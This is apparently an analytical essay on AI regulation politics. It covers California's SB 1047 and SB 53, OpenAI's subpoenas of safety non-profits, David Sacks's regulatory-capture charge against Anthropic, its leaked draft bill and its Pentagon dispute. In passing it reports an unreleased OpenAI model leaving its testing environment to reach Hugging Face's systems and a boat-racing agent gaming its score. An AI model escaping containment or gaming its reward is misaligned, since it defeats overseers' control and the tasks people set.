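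Amodei called the bill's burden "feasible" for companies like Anthropic and noted that some competitors had no safety protocol at all. The bill would therefore have made rivals do what Anthropic was already doing, which is the pattern that people who suspect regulatory capture look for. His position on liability is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because he wanted AI developers to share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and that would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits of unpredictable size.

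OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, because Kwon objected to a state enforcing safety protocols but didn't identify any duty that OpenAI couldn't perform. Kwon's warning about people leaving was also weak, because the bill covered companies that did business in California, wherever they were based.

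Kwon's point about expertise deserves more weight, since a state attorney general knows less about weapons than the federal government does. Amodei accepted that in theory these rules might be better set in federal law, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. Two years later, Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI. A company risks little by asking for federal regulation if Congress is unlikely to pass any.

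Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, made a similar complaint in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), writing that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once a real bill existed. Altman had asked for federal licensing, though, and SB 1047 was a state bill without licensing, so his position was not strictly inconsistent. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. To its credit, OpenAI had told its staff that they were free to support it.

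Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Meta had particular reason to worry because it let anyone download its Llama models and could not control what people did with them afterwards. The venture firm a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of small companies and open models. Few small companies would have spent $100 million on training, but many build on models from companies that do, so they could have suffered if Meta had stopped giving its models away. Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems".

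Elon Musk said on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. It would have applied to his own company, xAI, which was training models large enough to be covered, and to OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

These positions are hard to reconcile with the theory that leading companies wanted the bill as a barrier to competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the firms best able to afford compliance, and all three objected. Anthropic and Musk might have hoped to gain on stronger rivals, but that is a different accusation from saying the industry wrote rules to protect itself.

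Critics also attacked the motives of the bill's supporters. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. Opponents said he would profit from mandatory audits. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million of equity in response. This is good evidence of his sincerity, though it has no bearing on whether the audits were a good idea.

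### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main reason was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" (The Hill). He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

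Newsom's reasoning did not match what the bill's opponents had asked for. If small models are also dangerous, a good law would cover more developers, including the start-ups that investors said they were defending. Newsom also rejected Kwon's main argument, saying in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who favoured the bill, reproduced the message in full. He thought the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

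The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. In their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they promised to keep working on legislation. Encode Justice, later called Encode, went on to support SB 53 and received one of OpenAI's subpoenas.

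### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that SB 53 reflects the experts' findings. The bill relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had relied on audits and liability.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
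| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety policy | Write it, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
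| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) moved most of the cost onto companies that already sell a lot of AI. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on a start-up that had raised a lot of money, spent $150 million on training and sold almost nothing. Under SB 53, the same start-up has to report incidents and publish some basic information about its model, but it doesn't need a full safety framework. Costs also fell for big companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

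Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote. The endorsement was clearer than its letter on SB 1047, but it also required less sacrifice, because Anthropic already published a framework and reports on its models.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom with a different proposal. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it signed either the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. OpenAI already worked with the federal centre, and PYMNTS reports that the company had announced the week before that it would sign the European code.

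OpenAI (2025) presented Lehane's proposal as a way to avoid duplication, and said America might have struggled to win the Space Race if each state had regulated transistors separately. Duplicate paperwork is a real burden. But companies give most of their detailed safety documents to regulators under the European code, while SB 53 makes them publish their frameworks. The proposal could have let OpenAI avoid the requirement most useful to outsiders.

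Lehane had also warned about the burden on smaller companies. That argument was more reasonable in August than it looks now, because legislators did not add the $500 million revenue threshold until September. Even so, very few small companies train models with 10^26 operations. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but the other duties remain.

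Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Lehane then wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it, and Kwon said that the company had never opposed it. Kwon's statement is defensible only in the narrow sense that OpenAI did not ask for a veto in the letter, whereas it had asked legislators to reject SB 1047. OpenAI did ask for an exemption that it would probably have qualified for on the first day.

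Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment, but critics could now accuse it of breaking the law. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own to a high degree. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Fortune (2026) reports.

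### The subpoenas

Calvin and The Midas Project already had a quarrel with OpenAI, which had served them both with subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) in August 2025, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill, then described the episode on X in October. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) found that by 20 October at least seven non-profits had said they had received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

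OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of Musk's lawsuit over its conversion into a more conventional business. OpenAI (2025) had filed counterclaims in April accusing Musk of harassment, and in August a judge let some of them go ahead, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was secretly backing its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. According to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025), Kwon said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding.

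Kwon published the demands to Encode, and Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reprints all nine. Six concern Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, or a bid to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which go much further, OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode donor with dates and amounts, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". In its subpoena to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not mention the bill, but it also asked for every donor and everything about OpenAI's structure.

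The groups denied that Musk funded them. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, said it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. He wrote that he would have answered a question about Musk with "man I wish". He worried that the documents would identify journalists, former OpenAI employees and others who had spoken to him in confidence. Encode, which had lawyers working for free, refused to hand anything over, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason.

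Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, said that speaking up might put his whole career at risk, but wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with public information and should not become "a frightening power". Helen Toner, the former director, praised some of OpenAI's safety research but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

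No court appears to have ruled on whether the demands to the non-profits were proper. The closest ruling concerned Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. The magistrate judge at first let OpenAI gather evidence about the offer, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of that month the judge had blocked further inquiry into the offer and Meta's part in it for the time being. Kwon later said that the period for gathering evidence had closed, and most of OpenAI's questions to Encode went unanswered.

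### Fair inquiry or pressure

OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk had sought powerful allies without telling the public. According to a court filing that Fortune (2025) describes, he approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance his bid, though Zuckerberg never joined it. Musk had also been an important early donor to the Future of Life Institute, so it was reasonable to ask that group about him. The timing also looks less sinister given that Johnston's subpoena arrived on 19 August, within days of the ruling that let the counterclaims proceed.

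OpenAI had much less reason to suspect the other groups. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. He also said that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project and Ekō, another campaign group, had filed no brief in the case. They had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and all of them had criticised Musk. Page was not neutral, because he had worked with several of these groups on an open letter, but anyone can check most of this against public documents. He accepted that OpenAI had a right to ask outsiders about harassment by Musk, as long as its questions were narrow and had a basis.

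Kwon's best defence was that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That may explain much of the breadth, but it explains the request about SB 53 less well. In that request, OpenAI's lawyers asked specifically about Musk's role in Encode's work on the bill, but chose to ask a much broader question as well. For Musk's case, they did not need to know what Encode had said to legislators.

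James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. He said that answering or fighting the subpoenas would cost the groups a lot of money, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way towards non-profits. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. If so, nobody senior set out to scare the bill's supporters. OpenAI apparently didn't pursue Encode after it refused, which fits this explanation, since a company trying to wear down a tiny opponent could have gone back to the judge. However, Kwon had plainly read the requests by October, and he defended them as routine instead of withdrawing the broad ones.

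OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk, but it demanded far more information than it needed to answer that question. The evidence does not prove that its executives meant to intimidate anyone. Still, the demands made it harder for groups with one or three employees to criticize the company, and OpenAI could have foreseen that. The episode also counts against the company's claim to welcome outside scrutiny, because a former employee who had messaged Encode about SB 53, which was partly a bill to protect whistleblowers, now had to worry that OpenAI might read the messages.

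### Whether support for a weaker bill counts

Anthropic's critics can say that it helped to weaken SB 1047, gave the result lukewarm approval, and then endorsed a successor bill that required no audits and set small fines. David Sacks later made the opposite accusation, that the company was using state laws for regulatory capture.

Anthropic's support for the bill is informative, even though supporting a weak bill takes little commitment, because OpenAI and Google were in a similar position and responded differently. In 2024 they too had published safety frameworks, so their compliance costs should have been comparable, yet they opposed the bill or complained about it. The difference could be due to Anthropic's real concern about catastrophe, its interest in its reputation as the careful company, or the greater legal exposure of rivals with far more users.

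The amendments a company requests can reveal more than its final position on a bill. Anthropic asked legislators to remove powers that the state could have used against it, and its request about whistleblowers looks self-serving. But a sincere company might also fear that rigid rules would go out of date, and the bill that Amodei cautiously approved would still have required Anthropic to undergo audits and exposed it to lawsuits. Under OpenAI's proposal for SB 53, the company could have complied through commitments it had already made or announced. Both companies asked for a weaker law, but only Anthropic accepted substantial new duties in return.

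A weaker bill can also do more good than a stronger one if only the weaker one can pass. SB 53 is in force and SB 1047 is not. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 without its liability rules, so it is hard to say whether the companies that fought it made SB 53 weaker than it had to be.

OpenAI has since changed its position. Goryachev (2026) writes that on 22 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding cybersecurity rules and requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. A month earlier, it had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Willing (2026), the company now favours "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national one.

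Critics promptly accused OpenAI of trying to keep competitors out. One told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff, technology and committees would create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Whether they would depends on the threshold for the new duties. If only developers with more than $500 million in revenue had to comply, most start-ups would be exempt, but a rule for everyone who trains a frontier model would burden new entrants most. OpenAI's request is better evidence of sincerity than its earlier calls for federal action, because it names duties that would apply to its own training runs. It would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had made it before the Hugging Face incident, when the company had less need to repair its reputation.

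## David Sacks's charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

Two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of promoting state AI laws for its own benefit. Anthropic's critics have repeated the charge ever since.

### The October 2025 exchange

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. On 13 October, Clark had published a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In it, he compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

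Some of Clark's evidence was public, including Anthropic's own report on its latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which described growing signs that the model could recognise its situation. Clark also recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. A program learning a boat-racing game never finished the race because it scored more by driving its boat through the same barrel repeatedly, setting the boat on fire each time.

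Clark wanted the public to force companies to release data about jobs, mental health and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He named no bill and didn't ask for licences. But he also predicted a crisis, and said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take for a plan. He also attacked others' motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade everyone that AI is just a tool.

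Sacks answered on X by the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared the law to labelling food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone.

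Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic one of the good guys and criticized what appeared to be Elon Musk's xAI. Sacks replied that praise from a funder of "lawfare" against Trump told people all they needed to know, and Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, added "Indeed", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks also said that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. This is a different accusation from trying to shut out competitors for commercial gain, because a company might try to spread its politics even at a loss.

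Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement. He said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's main budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed 99 to 1. He also wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. In December he went to Washington to repair relations (Jones, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, 2025).

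### From disclosure to a "DMV for AI"

By June 2026 Amodei wanted much more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argued that transparency laws were suitable when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that AI models posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, which American manufacturers cannot sell until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design.

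Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency, or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, strong protection for model weights and prompt reports of safety incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

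The quarrel resumed in August on "All In", a podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't directly denied it, but the story is secondhand and Baker didn't name his sources. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives both sides.

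Amodei answered Baker in a post on X, saying that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in long queues for approval while China accepted no such constraint.

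Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, which weakens the comparison but also weakens Sacks's case. If a newcomer must spend billions of dollars on computing before it can compete, the cost of a safety test is unlikely to keep it out. A long wait for approval could harm the newcomer more, and the length of the wait would depend on how the regulator worked.

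Sacks's job had apparently changed by August 2026. In October 2025 Bloomberg called him the White House AI czar, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) used "AI and crypto czar". Kahn called him a "former" czar in August 2026. A month later CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as Trump's top adviser on AI and reported his remark that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". Both descriptions could be accurate if he had given up the czar's post but still advised the president. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), when leading companies proposed slowing down that month, he told them to do so without waiting for Washington.

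### What the charge requires

The accusation combines four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others:

1. Anthropic backs rules for AI.
2. The rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic.
3. Anthropic backs them for that reason.
4. People should therefore discount its warnings about AI.

Anthropic agrees that it backs regulation, and Amodei says it helped pass SB 53 and supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. Sacks went further, calling the company "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation. But Anthropic had never fully endorsed SB 1047, the stricter bill that came first, and it was not solely responsible for preserving the states' power to legislate, which 99 senators voted to keep. SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Sacks wrote that the regulatory frenzy was already damaging start-ups.

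### Who would carry the burden

Anthropic defends itself mostly by pointing to the exemptions it has proposed for small companies. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* shows that it first proposed them before Sacks attacked it. The table compares Anthropic's two proposals with SB 53 and with a bipartisan draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, which ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* summarises. The later figures for Anthropic come from the framework it published alongside Amodei's essay (Anthropic, 2026).

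| Proposal or law | Companies covered |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Revenue of about $100 million a year, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |
| SB 53, heaviest duties | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million |
| House draft, June 2026 | Any frontier model, and revenue above $50 million, with a separate category above $500 million |
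| Anthropic, June 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

These thresholds undermine the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small start-ups, because a ten-person company building an app would fall far below all of them. Amodei's point about customers is a weaker defense. Most start-ups that buy Claude don't compete with it, so Anthropic could look after them and still want fewer rivals.

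Companies just above the threshold have the most reason to worry. Suppose that compliance costs every covered company $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would pay about 0.015% of revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 2%, a share 130 times as large. Anthropic's test based on research spending would also cover a newcomer that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing, while SB 53's heaviest duties would not apply to it. Covering such a company has a sound safety rationale, because a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, but this is also the kind of newcomer most likely to threaten Anthropic's business.

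By contrast, a fine of 1% of revenue would cost Anthropic $650 million and the smaller company $5 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million regardless of the company's size, so on this point Anthropic asked for something much worse for itself than SB 53.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case for Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied. A careful regulator would therefore demand more evidence before an open release. Anthropic sells its main models through its own servers, so it would gain if free alternatives arrived later or not at all. As with SB 1047, an exemption would not protect small companies that build on open models. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that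 "leave room for open-weights models", without saying how much. The effect on open models is the best evidence in Sacks's case that the rules would favour Anthropic. But the main reason to test these models more strictly is that nobody can recall them, so the advantage to Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is bad.

A company can also gain by helping to design the tests. It can steer them towards dangers it already measures, so that a competitor with different methods has to pay for new work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have passed modest rules that mirror existing industry practice, while stricter bills stalled. That pattern would be expected if leading companies had shaped the laws, but legislators also find it easier to require something that several companies have shown to be possible.

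Amodei's choice of regulator counts strongly against Sacks's charge. A firm seeking regulatory capture normally wants a friendly regulator, but Amodei proposed giving the power to block models to an administration whose AI adviser had spent months attacking him. That administration was ready to use such power on Anthropic. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 because of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

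### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes three theories about why AI companies warn of disaster: to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that exclude competitors. He considers all three "clearly false".

Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for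 their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Alexander also cites people who left the companies, such as Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI to start a research non-profit, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company.

This is good evidence, though Alexander overstates it a little. Hinton worked at Google until he began his campaign, so he was not an outsider while he formed his view. People who answer a survey about AI may be more worried than those who ignore it. Alexander also mentions that the third prizewinner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, which hints at the kind of attack on motives that he wants others to drop. Still, the survey would have to be very misleading for it to be plausible that Anthropic invented the fear of AI.

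His second reason is that the founders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. In a 62-page record dated October 2013, Amodei debates the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped AI organisations could cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

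These records show that Amodei held the belief before he had a financial interest in Anthropic, which did not exist in 2013. That makes them better evidence than anything he could say now, but they don't explain why he prefers one law to another in 2026. Sacks might also reply that a coalition of leading laboratories is what he fears.

Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The year's events partly support him. The White House publicly attacked Amodei over his warnings, and they did not spare his newest model from restrictions. In August Baker complained that these warnings had turned the public against AI and made data centres harder to build. If that is right, the warnings hurt a company that needs data centres, and critics cannot easily argue that they are also a clever way to make money. But a strategy that hurts a company at first can still benefit it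 if the eventual law is favourable enough, and companies do sometimes pursue foolish strategies.

Together, the three reasons defeat the claim that Anthropic made up the danger, and they seriously weaken the argument that its interests are grounds for doubting its warnings. Most of Clark's evidence was public or available from people with nothing to sell. Listeners should still be careful with evidence that only Anthropic can see, such as the results of unpublished tests.

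Alexander's reply doesn't answer Baker's view that Amodei is sincere and would also profit. A sincere person with several ways to reduce a danger can choose the one that suits his company, perhaps without noticing. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. That gives Anthropic a reason to want fewer competitors, but it is not evidence that this motive shaped any particular proposal.

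Others worry about the effect of the rules, whatever the motive behind them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Richard Ngo, commenting on the post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, thought that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe had given little thought to how capture might make that catastrophe harder to prevent. His point matters especially to supporters of strong rules, because a captured regulator could approve dangerous models from favoured companies.

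### The leaked bill

The day after Alexander published, Politico released a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, noted that the 37-page bill does not name Anthropic and treated the link as unconfirmed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has since confirmed the link.

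The draft was weaker than Amodei's June proposal on the points that would have constrained Anthropic most. Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private testers, but the draft would have let testers certify themselves and take payment from the companies they tested, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court's first order would last 45 days. The bill would also have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

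Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought that business interests had won. He reports the view of Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft required judges to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim did think the draft dealt better with security and with models that escape control than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

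Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the damage threshold came from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of a substantial power, and that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to leave the states a larger role. After the government's action against Fable 5, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved as protection against unfair officials. But the same rule would also protect a reckless competitor when officials were acting fairly.

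The draft is awkward for Sacks too. A company that wanted to use regulation to keep competitors out would probably ask for costly licences and demanding audits. Anthropic's draft had neither, and cheap audits would have helped its smaller competitors too. The draft fits the opposite accusation much better, that the industry gets weak rules and then stops the states from passing stronger ones. It is also the best evidence that Anthropic's interests affect the details of what it asks for, even if its fear of AI is genuine.

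### Sacks's own interests

Sacks invests in technology companies, so the same questions apply to him. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that he has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency and has steered policy to benefit the industry. The project campaigns against corporate influence in government and, as the title shows, is openly critical of the people it covers.

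In an investigation published in November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with some tie to AI. The White House had given him two ethics waivers that year, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, which allowed him to work on policy that could affect his remaining holdings. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and the rest were too small to compromise his work. Sacks denied any conflict of interest and said the newspaper had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline.

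The count of 449 may exaggerate Sacks's financial interest, because by 2025 a great many software companies advertised some connection with AI, and the count doesn't measure how much money is at stake. But he has a fairly direct interest in the argument with Anthropic. When he accused the company of harming start-ups, he held public office and owned stakes in many start-ups. 404 Media observed that many critics of the AI industry would agree that its warnings are self-serving, but would find the point more compelling from someone other than Sacks or Musk.

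Others can check Sacks's arguments about open-weight models and slow approvals, so his investments matter less there than they do to his judgment, as an official, that fear of AI is a panic. The waivers show that the White House knew about the conflict and permitted it. That is a defence against a charge of breaking the rules, but it gives the public little reason for confidence. His public filings omitted the value of the stakes he kept and the dates he sold the others. Publishing both would have let outsiders judge how much he stood to gain.

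## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its revised safety policy

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government punished it. The refusal is some of the best evidence for trusting the company. Some of the best evidence against trusting it is the new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published the same day Hegseth made his demand. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to stop developing a model whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

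### The demand and the refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

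That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. When he met Amodei, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

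Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, but accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He added that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

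### The government's measures

On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

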